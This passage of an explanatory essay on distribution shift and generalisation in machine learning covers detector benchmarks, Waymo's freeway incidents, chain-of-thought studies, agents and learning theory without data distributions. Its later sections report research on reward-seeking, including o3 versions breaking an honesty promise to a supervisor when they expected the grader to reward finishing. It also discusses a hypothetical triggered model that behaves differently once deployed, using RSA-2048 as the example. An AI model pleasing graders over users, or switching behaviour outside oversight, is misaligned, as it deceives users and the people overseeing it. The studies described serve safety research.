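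Such scores can hide serious errors. MAGE covers ten topic domains, such as restaurant reviews and news. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine domains and tested them on the tenth, repeating this with each domain as the test. The average ranking score was 0.934. But out of 5,000 human-written texts from the unseen domains, the detectors gave 3,019 (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. The ranking score stayed high because most of the AI-written texts received even higher probabilities. A school that treated 95% as proof would have accused most of the human writers. When Shen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detectors flagged only 1% of human texts, they caught 58.8% of the AI-written ones on average. Adapting the detector with ten labelled examples of each type from the new domain, and combining the result with the original, raised this to 69.0%.

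The MAGE result is a weak test of broad training data, since the other three benchmarks are narrower than MAGE. The study also gives some evidence that broad data can work. A detector trained on all of MAGE, with 437,000 texts from ten domains and 27 AI models, averaged 0.988 on a fifth collection not used in training. But the same detector scored only 0.718 on FAID, and a user could not have predicted from its training data which result to expect. Shen and colleagues conclude that no training set can include every topic and AI model that a detector will meet. New AI models appear constantly, so even a training set that was complete today would become outdated.

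*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) accepts that models like CLIP have probably seen most existing domains, and infers that researchers need harder tests. It reports that data new to CLIP require different training methods from those that do well on the usual benchmarks. Besides affecting benchmark scores, domain contamination may therefore lead researchers to select methods that suit familiar styles but not new ones.

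### Waymo in 2026

Driverless cars have to deal with whatever happens on the road, and Waymo's have driven enough to produce meaningful statistics. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

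The freeway incidents don't show that construction closures were rare or absent in Waymo's training data. A car might enter a closure because of an outdated map, a faulty rule or a planning mistake, which more examples of closures would not necessarily correct. The low crash rate is not evidence of complete coverage either, because the average over 270 million miles can be low even if the cars handle some uncommon situations badly.

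As with the X-ray program, the relevant figure depends on the decision. The average matters for judging whether driverless cars make the roads safer overall, but a regulator deciding whether to allow them on freeways this month has to consider how they behave at a closure, where road workers may be standing in the lane. California's restriction deals with the problem without new training data by removing freeways from the cases the cars have to handle.

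## Language models and agents: what broad training settles and what it leaves open

Language models receive more varied inputs than a car's camera, which shows only roads. A user can ask for a recipe, a contract or a proof, or describe a task that nobody has set before. The view that broad training data cover every input a model will receive is most plausible for language models, because developers train them on a large part of what people have published. Some people hold that the models still work only "inside the training distribution", while others doubt that the phrase means anything for a model trained on so much.

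Jeremy Howard, who helped to invent modern language models in 2018, argued in an interview released in March 2026 that they can't go beyond combinations of what people have written. A forum post, *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, gives lightly edited excerpts. Howard uses language models constantly, and they type about 90% of his new code. He accepts that they can do creative-seeming things, because there are so many possible combinations. But his research often takes him to problems that nobody has worked on, and he reports that several times a day he sees a model switch from very clever to missing the most basic facts. He compares this to fitting a curve, which behaves well among the data points but can shoot off in any direction past the last one.

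Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Anthropic had its model Claude use the language Rust to write a compiler for the language C, without giving it any compiler's source code. Howard calls this a kind of style transfer, because the training data contained many copies of Chris Lattner's widely used compiler software, as well as plenty of Rust. He says Claude's compiler even repeats a design choice that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that nobody else had made. The repeated mistake is good evidence that the model drew on Lattner's work, but weaker evidence about what models can't do, since a human programmer who had studied the same software might also have copied it.

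One commenter on the post replied that the phrase loses its meaning once it covers every existing text and every recombination of those texts, however abstract. It is then hard to name anything outside the distribution. Saying after a failure that the model must have left the distribution explains nothing unless somebody could have predicted the failure. The photograph from Norway raised the same problem, because without a criterion stated in advance, people can label an input "outside" to fit the result.

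The commenter thinks models usually fail because they lack information about the user's situation, such as which approaches the user has tried and why they didn't work. If so, a longer description of the problem should help a lot, whereas it should help little if the obstacle is novelty, as Howard suggests. The commenter finds that it does help a lot, but this is one person's experience, as are the daily failures Howard describes.

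### New items, new combinations and new kinds of task

Three kinds of novelty are easy to confuse. A sentence that nobody has written before is a new item in ordinary translation from French. Translating a French contract into an English sonnet is probably a new combination of familiar operations. Translating from a language absent from the training data, with only a grammar book, is closer to a new kind of task.

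Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, separated these cases by training language models from scratch on an artificial language, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The tasks were built from two operations. Operation A replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Operation B moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in turn, and the model had to write both the intermediate word and the final one.

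| What was new in the test | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new operation or pair | AA | AA | 100% |
| The combination | AA, AB, BA | BB | 0.01% |
| One operation | AA | AB | 0% |
| Both operations | AA | BB | 0% |

The mistakes were systematic. Models trained on AB, BA and BB and tested on AA always got the intermediate word right and almost never the final one. On an unfamiliar pair, they tended to follow the most similar familiar pair. For APPLE, that means writing NCCYR and then CCYRN, although applying A twice gives APPLE again. Models trained only on AB and tested on BA always got the final word right, because A and B give the same result in either order, but always got the intermediate word wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

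The 0.01% result for new combinations is less damning than it looks. In the training data for that test, every B in first place was followed by an A. The rules "after B, do A" and "do whatever the task says" therefore both fitted the data perfectly, and nothing in the data favored the second. Real text shows each operation in far more settings. Adding examples of the new pair, at a rate of about 1.5 in 10,000, was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly. The experiments included models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the failure is not limited to tiny networks, but it may be limited to very narrow training.

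Zhao and colleagues also prove that the deployment error is at most the training error, plus a term for sample size, plus a multiple of the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. This upper bound permits failure under a large shift but can't show that failure must happen. When P and Q have no inputs in common, it allows a loss of twice the maximum, so it doesn't restrict the loss.

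### Learning a task from the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how varied the training tasks must be for in-context learning to work on kinds of tasks that were absent from training.

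Each task was a list of ten hidden weights. The prompt gave up to 50 examples, each with ten input numbers and their weighted sum, and the model had to predict the sum for new inputs. Ten examples without noise are enough to work out the weights exactly, so the prompt contained all the information the model needed. Each list of weights defines a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all lay within some angle of a fixed direction, while the test tasks could lie in any direction.

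When that angle was small, the models did well only on tasks from the training region. Once it reached about 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135 degrees. When there were too few distinct training tasks, the models memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the same region.

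An ideal statistician who was sure that every task came from the training region would never guess weights outside it. Goddard and colleagues point out that their models could succeed outside the region only because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. The narrowly trained models needed fewer examples than the more broadly trained ones for tasks inside their region.

The angles make the generalisation look larger than it was. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a region of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions, and one of 135 degrees more than 99%. The models therefore generalised fully only when training left out very few directions. But some of the omitted tasks were 60 degrees from the nearest training task, and models trained on a 45-degree region, which contains less than 1% of directions, had some success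 on the opposite side. Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions with nonlinear problems. Within each experiment, though, all the tasks had the same form, even the distant ones, so the results don't show whether the models would generalise to new kinds of task.

### Whether discoveries are recombinations

Howard's claim is mainly about research, where a new combination can be very valuable. In *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he extends it to mathematics, which he knows less well than computer science. Mathematicians had told him that language models were the first to solve some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, but only by combining closely related results, without any spark of insight.

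A model can't have copied the solution to a problem nobody had solved before, so even on Howard's account models can find new results. In a sense every proof recombines known steps, because each line follows from earlier ones by accepted rules. Another commenter on the post argues that human inventions work similarly. Solving a hard problem usually requires combining about three to five ideas, which would explain why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time, soon after the last idea appears.

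On this view, the models of early 2026 knew far more existing ideas than any person but were worse at combining them, and even worse at inventing a missing one. This would be a difference of degree that later models might reduce, rather than a fixed limit set by the training data.

Great inventions are a poor test of whether language models can go beyond their training data, because people can argue endlessly about how new each one was. One suggestion is to test models on small departures from familiar tasks instead. Melanie Mitchell and collaborators, for example, found weaknesses when they slightly altered the alphabet in puzzles about strings of letters. Repeating such tests on successive models would show whether the weakness is shrinking. It would also meet the objection about explaining failures afterwards, because the tester decides in advance what counts as new.

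### Looking up what the parameters lack

Suppose the car maker offers its customers a chatbot, and an owner asks whether yesterday's recall covers her car. The model can't have learned the answer in training, because training ended before the recall existed. The chatbot can still find the answer by reading the recall list, if it has access to it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a general argument from cases like this in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. Most methods for handling distribution shift adjust the model, either before or during deployment. Wang and colleagues argue that no practical adjustment can enable a model to handle requests that depend on information absent from all the available data, or requests that need exact calculation beyond what its parameters can carry out, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers.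 An agent, meaning a system that can act and observe the results, can search for the information or use a calculator.

They state formally that a model with outside resources can handle at least as much as the model alone, which they acknowledge is true by definition. Their argument about information is hard to dispute, but their argument about calculation is only a sketch, and it depends on which adjustments count as practical.

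The earlier formula for missing variables shows why looking things up helps. The right answer y depends on the question x and on something unrecorded, u, which here is the recall list. P(y|x) changes whenever the company issues a recall, but P(y|x, u) does not, because the answer follows from the question and the list in the same way every week. Fetching u lets the agent use P(y|x, u) instead of P(y|x).

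Wang and colleagues require an agent, unlike a search engine, to diagnose how a request is unusual, choose among several responses, use some outside resource, and check the result, starting again if the check fails. The diagnosis must account for the different stages of a language model's training. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then on instructions with example answers, and often afterwards on people's preferences between answers. A coding question in an odd format may resemble plenty of the text but none of the instructions. The model then has the knowledge it needs but misunderstands the request, so searching for more information won't help.

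Diagnosis is the weak point, because an agent has to detect that it lacks something, and a fluent wrong answer gives no sign of this. The commenter who blamed missing information similarly complained that a model is unreliable until it has enough background, so it is also unreliable at collecting that background, and every later step suffers. The final check can correct mistakes only if it measures what the user wants, and a model may learn to satisfy the check instead of the user.

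### Many models with the same score

The Camelyon17 tissue images gave an example of underspecification, a problem Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named in 2020. Even the random numbers that set a network's starting point can determine which of many equally accurate models a developer gets.

For language models one can state the problem exactly. Training tries to match the model's distribution over texts, q, to the distribution of the training data, p. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the expected loss on held-out text equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

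KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s)·ln[p(s)/q(s)], summed over texts s

A text with p(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. If some opening never occurs under p, two models can both reach the minimum loss and continue that opening in completely different ways.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The opening "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still obey the first by adding "bb". After ordinary training, a small network completed such openings with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas an untrained network never did. The researchers then trained two more networks with an extra signal, which taught one to follow the matching rule on such openings and the other to break it. All three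 networks reached the same minimal test loss, but how often they followed the matching rule on these openings varied widely.

Nothing in the loss rewards the 43.7%, so it must come from the design of the network and the way training searches for parameters, which researchers call inductive bias. This bias can evidently lead a model to apply a rule beyond its training data, but in this simple case it did so less than half the time.

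Few openings have zero probability in practice, since the web contains a little of almost everything, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose that prompts of some kind make up one text in a billion, that the right continuation has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and that a model swaps these probabilities. Its divergence increases by 10⁻⁹ × 0.8 × ln 9, or about 0.000000002. No realistic test would detect this increase, although the model gives the wrong answer to nearly every such prompt.

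Reizinger and colleagues proved that, for an idealised distribution of text, a model can match the distribution arbitrarily closely and still fail to learn from the examples in a sufficiently long prompt. The proof shows only that such models exist. Ordinary training may rarely find them, and real language models do learn in context. But their low loss doesn't explain why they do, so it can't guarantee that they will on every kind of prompt.

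### Two goals, one reward

Training can also leave a model's goal underspecified. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a grader gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when two goals earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour after deployment, and the model learns the unintended one.

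In a well-known example from 2022, an agent played a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin. A test of whether it could get past the obstacles in the new levels would have missed the problem, because the agent had kept that ability.

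More varied training is the obvious remedy. If designers put the coin in a random place in one level out of 20, an agent that always runs to the right misses most of those coins and loses up to 5% of its reward, so training can favor reaching the coin over running to the right. Similarly, adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training data penalizes a classifier that relies on grass to identify cows.

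Broad training can't expose one goal, which is to earn the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose a model has to repair a program and the grader runs a set of tests. If the tests are good, a model whose goal is to pass them does the same work and earns the same reward as one whose goal is to repair the program, but if they are poor, it earns more. Adding more kinds of task doesn't penalise a model that correctly predicts each grader. Developers also can't add rewarded examples without a grader, because the grader supplies the reward. Any use in which nobody scores the model therefore differs from training in a way that more of this training can't cover.

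### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Asking a model about its grader is unreliable because the model may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users and explained that graders would reward this. They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what different parties prefer, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the two copies then write different code, the researchers can tell whose preference they follow.

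The documents had to describe parties with conflicting wishes, because in early trials they described only what one party wanted, and models inferred that the others wanted the same. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

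They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided increasingly with the grader on neutral matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that later versions were simply better at using whatever the documents taught them, which should have affected every pairing.

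In another test, the model promised its supervisor to be honest, and then could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the later version's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model honest. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. In a separate measurement, the two versions wrote openly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts, so counting such statements would have shown almost no difference between them.

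The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. On some tests the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. Because the run had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The training did not make Olmo 3 favour its grader. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, since the two models and their training differ in many ways.

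### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to measure the separate pressures behind such changes, which people have mostly argued about in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

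A related study gives a simple picture of how training selects traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology. Let s be a response's score for some trait, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. If the trait scores of individual responses stay fixed, then

change in average s = Cov(w, s)

Suppose 30% of a model's responses include a check of the arithmetic, and training makes those responses 1.1 times as probable. The share rises to 33%, even if the grader looks only at the final answer. A trait that never appears has no covariance with anything, so this process can't spread it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems and tracked some of its internal features. They trained only later layers, so that the features of any response stayed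 fixed. The equation accurately accounted for changes in the features' average activity over 20 training steps.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which enough variety in training tasks makes reward-seeking dominate, even from a low starting probability. A simple calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each kind of task has a narrow rule that earns full reward only there, while reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, earns full reward on every task. Each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds on that task by 1.01, and training lasts for 1,000 steps. With one kind of task, the rule and the habit gain equally. With ten kinds in equal shares, each rule gains from only 100 steps and the habit from all 1,000, so the habit gains on each rule by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,750. A habit that began with a thousandth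 of a rule's weight ends with nearly eight times as much. With two kinds, the factor is only about 145, and the habit stays rare.

This argument assumes that the habit is a single one, so practice on any task strengthens it for all the others. If a model has to learn separately what graders want in coding, in mathematics and in conversation, the advantage shrinks or disappears. The toy model can't show which is true of real models. Neither can the results for o3, because they compare earlier and later points of one run, not runs with more and less variety.

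### What variety does rule out

Training in varied environments discourages all narrow shortcuts in the same way. A shortcut such as always running to the right, or recognising one hospital's X-ray machine, earns full reward in only a few environments, so training favours it less as developers add others. Doing what the user intends is as general as seeking reward, so variety should favour both over narrow rules.

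The quality of the grading determines whether training favors one of these two habits over the other. If the grader always rewards what the user intends, both gain equally. If it is wrong in 2% of training steps, and only the reward-seeking habit gains in those steps, the arithmetic above gives that habit an advantage of 1.2 to 1 after 1,000 steps and hundreds of millions to 1 after 100,000. On this reasoning, developers who widen their training without improving its graders remove the crude shortcuts but give the model more practice at satisfying flawed graders.

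Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can also spread across settings. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models improved on several broader tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend) after reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models and data in *Beneficial Trait RL*. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B did better on such traits in subject areas left out of training, and it resisted prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien tentatively attribute to the quality of their artificial data and to newer models having less room to improve.

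Either habit could produce these gains. A model that has learned to be truthful should do well on a test of truthfulness, but so should one that has learned that graders like truthful answers and assumes that somebody is grading the test. Giving copies of such a model opposite beliefs about the grader, before and after the training, would help distinguish the two habits.

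## Accounts of learning that assume no data-generating distribution

Nearly every calculation so far assumes that training data come from a distribution P and deployment data from a distribution Q. Höltgen and Williamson deny that such distributions exist for data about people. Other researchers leave that question open and prove results that hold for any sequence of data. In their theories, distribution shift has a different meaning or none. The standard view is still in use. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (November 2026) defines the "true probability" of the next observation by the process that generates the data. It calls a machine's output "subjective" because it may differ from the true probability.

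### The loan applicant with a rare profile

One way to define the true distribution is as the complete record of a population, such as everyone who applies for a loan in some country over 20 years. A bank's dataset is then a sample from that record. Höltgen and Williamson test this definition on a rare profile. Suppose that, among millions of borrowers, only three match a description x that includes a very high income and other favourable facts, and two of the three happen to default. In the complete record, the probability of default given x is 2/3. A bank that relied on this number would reject the next applicant with the profile, although people with high incomes generally repay. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that the bank shouldn't want the number even if it could have it. The bank wants a pattern that holds across many similar profiles, and one more borrower could change the 2/3 to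 1/2 or 3/4.

A defender of true distributions can reply that 2/3 is only an observed frequency, and that the true probability behind it might be 3%. But nobody could then observe the distribution, even with data on everybody, and Höltgen and Williamson see no reason to believe in it. They don't think quantum physics provides a reason either. Even if the world is indeterministic, the physical chance of heads could differ from one coin toss to the next because of tiny differences in conditions that nobody can measure.

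They also point out that the usual theory assumes data are sampled with replacement, whereas people are sampled without replacement. Suppose two of the three borrowers applied in the past and defaulted, while the third will apply next year and repay. The default rate across all three is still 2/3, but the right prediction for the remaining borrower is that she will repay.

One could instead say that the past borrowers came from P and the future one from Q. The default rate for the profile then falls from 100% to 0%, the largest concept shift possible, though perhaps nothing about lending has changed. Höltgen and Williamson object that a shift can be almost arbitrary when each probability depends on two or three people, and that talk of shift compares two abstract entities, which makes the comparison between the actual populations harder to grasp. The objection is strong for detailed profiles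 like this one but weaker for broad groups. If the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%, anyone can check this by counting the photographs in each set, without assuming that P and Q exist.

### A theorem about finite populations

Accounts that assume no data-generating distribution need another way to explain why patterns in old data often hold in new data. Höltgen and Williamson explain this by counting. If 10 of 20 borrowers default, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20, and in 97.7% of them the chosen group contains between three and seven defaulters. If 1,000 of 2,000 borrowers default, the default rate in the chosen half is between 45% and 55% in more than 99.99% of the possible choices. These percentages come from counting combinations and don't require assigning a probability to anything.

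Their theorem extends this to learning. Take l + k labelled examples, choose l of them for training, and leave at least as many over (k ≥ l). Let h be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, the measure of flexibility that equals 3 for straight lines in a plane. Then the share of possible training sets for which some classifier's error rate on the training set differs by more than ε from its error rate on the remaining examples is less than

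9·(2l)^h/h!·exp(−ε²l/4)

The proof adapts one by Vapnik and has three steps:

1. Choose a test set of l examples from those left over. If a classifier's error rate on everything left over is more than ε away from its training error, then for at least half of the possible test sets its test error is more than ε/2 away. Bad training sets are therefore at most twice as common as pairs of sets with a gap above ε/2.
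2. On the 2l examples in such a pair, the class can produce fewer than 1.5·(2l)^h/h! different patterns of answers.
3. For any one pattern, at most a share 3·exp(−ε²l/4) of the ways to divide the 2l examples in half gives a gap above ε/2.

Multiplying 2, 1.5 and 3 gives the 9 in the formula.

Suppose h is 3 and ε is 0.05. With 20,000 training examples, the formula gives about 360 million, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The result falls below 1 at around 56,500 examples and is about 10⁻¹¹ at 100,000. For large neural networks, the formula is as uninformative as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original bound.

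The more serious limitation is that the theorem does not show that dividing the examples into past and future is typical of the possible divisions. If a recession begins halfway through the 20 years, most of the defaults fall in the second half, and the division is one of the rare ones that the theorem allows for. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that turning the count into a probability requires assuming that every draw is equally probable, which is a form of exchangeability. The theorem applies directly when somebody draws lots, as in a survey that picks households at random from a register. In other cases, analysts need some reason to think that the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and Höltgen and Williamson want them to state that reason for each field.

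### Competing with experts on any sequence

Another theory drops the idea of a population too. A forecaster predicts outcomes one at a time. Before each outcome, N "experts", which can be people, programs or simple rules, announce their predictions. After the outcome, the forecaster and each expert receive a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. In *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues studied yes-or-no outcomes this way, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

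In the easiest case, at least one expert is never wrong, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The forecaster can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong forecast removes at least half of those experts, so with 100 experts the forecaster makes at most six mistakes.

Usually no expert is perfect, and the forecaster has to reduce an expert's influence gradually. In the method that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), an expert whose total loss so far is L has weight e^(−ηL), and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions. The loss has to be convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. If the number of rounds, T, is known in advance, the best choice of η gives

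forecaster's total loss − best expert's total loss ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 152. At the corresponding η, an expert whose total loss is 38 higher than another's has a tenth of the other's weight. If T is unknown, a version that shrinks η over time has a bound of about 304.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts. This total is never smaller than the weight of the best expert, which stays fairly high if that expert does well. Every loss the forecaster incurs reduces the total, because the forecaster's loss is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses, and experts who incur losses also lose weight. The forecaster therefore cannot lose far more than the best expert, since the total weight would then fall below that expert's weight. The argument uses only the losses that actually occur, so it holds even if an adversary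 who knows the method chooses every outcome.

The forecaster needs to be able to hedge, for example by predicting a 70% chance of rain. If it had to answer yes or no by a fixed rule, an adversary could make it wrong every time. But if one expert always answered "yes" and another always answered "no", at least one of them would be right at least half the time. The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing its answer at random with suitable probabilities, and the bound then applies to its expected number of mistakes.

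The guarantee only limits the forecaster's mistakes relative to those of the best expert. If the best of 100 experts is wrong 4,900 times out of 10,000, the bound allows the forecaster 5,052 mistakes, more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. Höltgen and Williamson also argue that without assumptions about the future, nobody can determine how good predictions will be in absolute terms.

Changes over time also affect which experts are worth including. Suppose expert A is perfect for 5,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, expert B does the reverse, and no other expert does better overall. The best expert's total loss is then 5,000, and the forecaster's is at most 5,152. The forecaster could add every rule of the form "follow one expert until round t, then another". There are 100 × 100 × 10,000, or 100 million, such rules. The logarithm of that number is four times the logarithm of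 100, so the bound on regret only doubles, to about 303. The rule that switches from A to B at the right moment makes no errors, so the forecaster's total loss is at most about 303. In this theory, a shift does little harm if the experts include one that allows for it.

As Perdomo and Recht explain in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a forecaster with low regret on every sequence can also be turned into a good classifier for the standard case of i.i.d. data, by running it through the training set and then picking at random one of the prediction rules it used along the way. The classifier's expected risk exceeds that of the best expert by at most the regret divided by T, here about 1.5 percentage points. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a bound for choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite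 class when the data are i.i.d. With 100 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this bound is also 1.5 points. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption therefore doesn't make the bound larger, but the bound then covers only the losses in past rounds, not the expected loss on the next example.

### High scores without foresight

Perdomo and Recht's tutorial covers a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, in which each forecast is chosen to correct past errors. In the simplest example, the goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome, and predicting the previous outcome each time is enough. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T, whatever the outcomes are.

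If rainy and dry days alternate, this forecaster is wrong every day and still meets its goal almost perfectly. Perdomo and Recht give a similar warning about forecasts of a range. Someone who must give a number that the outcome will stay below 90% of the time can do so without looking at any data, by announcing an absurdly high number on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. More demanding goals rule out such tricks. One such goal is for forecasts to match outcomes on average within each of many groups, and Perdomo and Recht show how to achieve this for groups chosen in advance. Höltgen and Williamson reply that such a guarantee amounts to predicting each group's base rate, which is much less than people expect from a learning system.

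Perdomo and Recht write that anyone can compute the rate of past successes, regardless of how the next outcome relates to the earlier ones. Treating that rate as a forecast requires assuming that the process stays stable, which no statistic of the past data can establish. They conclude that these methods are useful only when compared with meaningful baselines.

### A mixture of all programs

The guarantees depend on the choice of experts. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that includes every possible expert, meaning every computer program that gives probabilities for the next symbol of a sequence. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Each time a symbol arrives, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the symbol. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs'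 probabilities.

Bounds of this kind can handle infinitely many experts if their starting weights differ. In *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011), the penalty for competing with expert i grows with ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is its starting weight. Solomonoff's mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that a program of length ℓ bits gives it. If the loss on each symbol is −ln of the probability given to it, the mixture's total loss is therefore higher than the program's by at most ℓ·ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693, however long the sequence.

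Distribution shift has no strict meaning in Solomonoff induction, because each program describes the whole sequence, including any changes in it. For example, "summer photographs until October, then winter ones" is a single hypothesis. Specifying one of 10,000 possible dates for a change takes about 13 bits, which adds about 9 to the bound. No computer can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to determine which programs will ever produce an output, so it serves as an ideal with which to compare practical methods.

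Researchers in AI safety have used this ideal to argue that removing the i.i.d. assumption does not remove the dangers associated with distribution shift. Wrong answers usually have no consequences while a system is in training, but they may have serious ones when it is in use. A harmful program could make the same predictions as a harmless one, and so fit the data equally well, but then err at a moment when an error would do great damage. On this view, "distributional shift" is a metaphor for a problem that remains in a theory without distributions.

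The argument's strength depends on how long the harmful program is. If it is the harmless program with a 20-bit trigger added, it starts with about a millionth of the harmless program's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the trigger, so that ratio doesn't change before then, and the harmful program has a negligible influence on the forecast. The argument therefore works only if some harmful program is about as short as the harmless one, perhaps because it predicts well in order to pursue a goal of its own. Nobody knows whether such programs would have much weight in the mixture.

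The argument also shows that a bound on total loss doesn't restrict when the losses occur. The figure of 152 assumed that the loss in any single round is at most 1. If one mistake can produce a loss of M, the bound becomes M times as large. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that, for some kinds of loss, an adversary can then force any forecaster to lose an amount proportional to M·ln N even though one expert never errs. If two experts have agreed for 9,999 rounds, their records give no reason to prefer either of them in round 10,000.

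### Whether i.i.d. data remove the need for a prior

AI safety researchers have also debated whether i.i.d. data make such assumptions about hypotheses unnecessary. One side argued that they do not, because the car maker's 50,000 training photographs are compatible with infinitely many distributions. For any new photograph, some of these distributions make it likely and others make it almost impossible, so no test can establish that it came from the same distribution as the rest. On this view, a model does well on new photographs because its training method is biased towards some explanations. This bias acts as a prior even when the data are i.i.d., so i.i.d. data give no protection if the prior favours harmful explanations.

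The other side answered that this was the no-free-lunch theorem restated, and that it hardly matters in practice because a model whose prior suited the data badly would do badly on held-out data and nobody would deploy it. That answer works for ordinary incompetence, but less well for a model that behaves differently once it is in use. Training and deployment always differ in something, even if only the date, and a model could respond to that difference. The standard example is a model that checks whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a very large number set as a public challenge, and changes its behaviour if so.

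Both sides came to agree that a model's score is trustworthy when the held-out data resemble deployment, whereas training data that resemble the held-out data help the model score well. A company can make its held-out data resemble deployment by checking a random sample of the answers the model gives in use. If it checks 10,000 of the million answers given in March, it can be 95% confident that the error rate for all million is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, because Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement.

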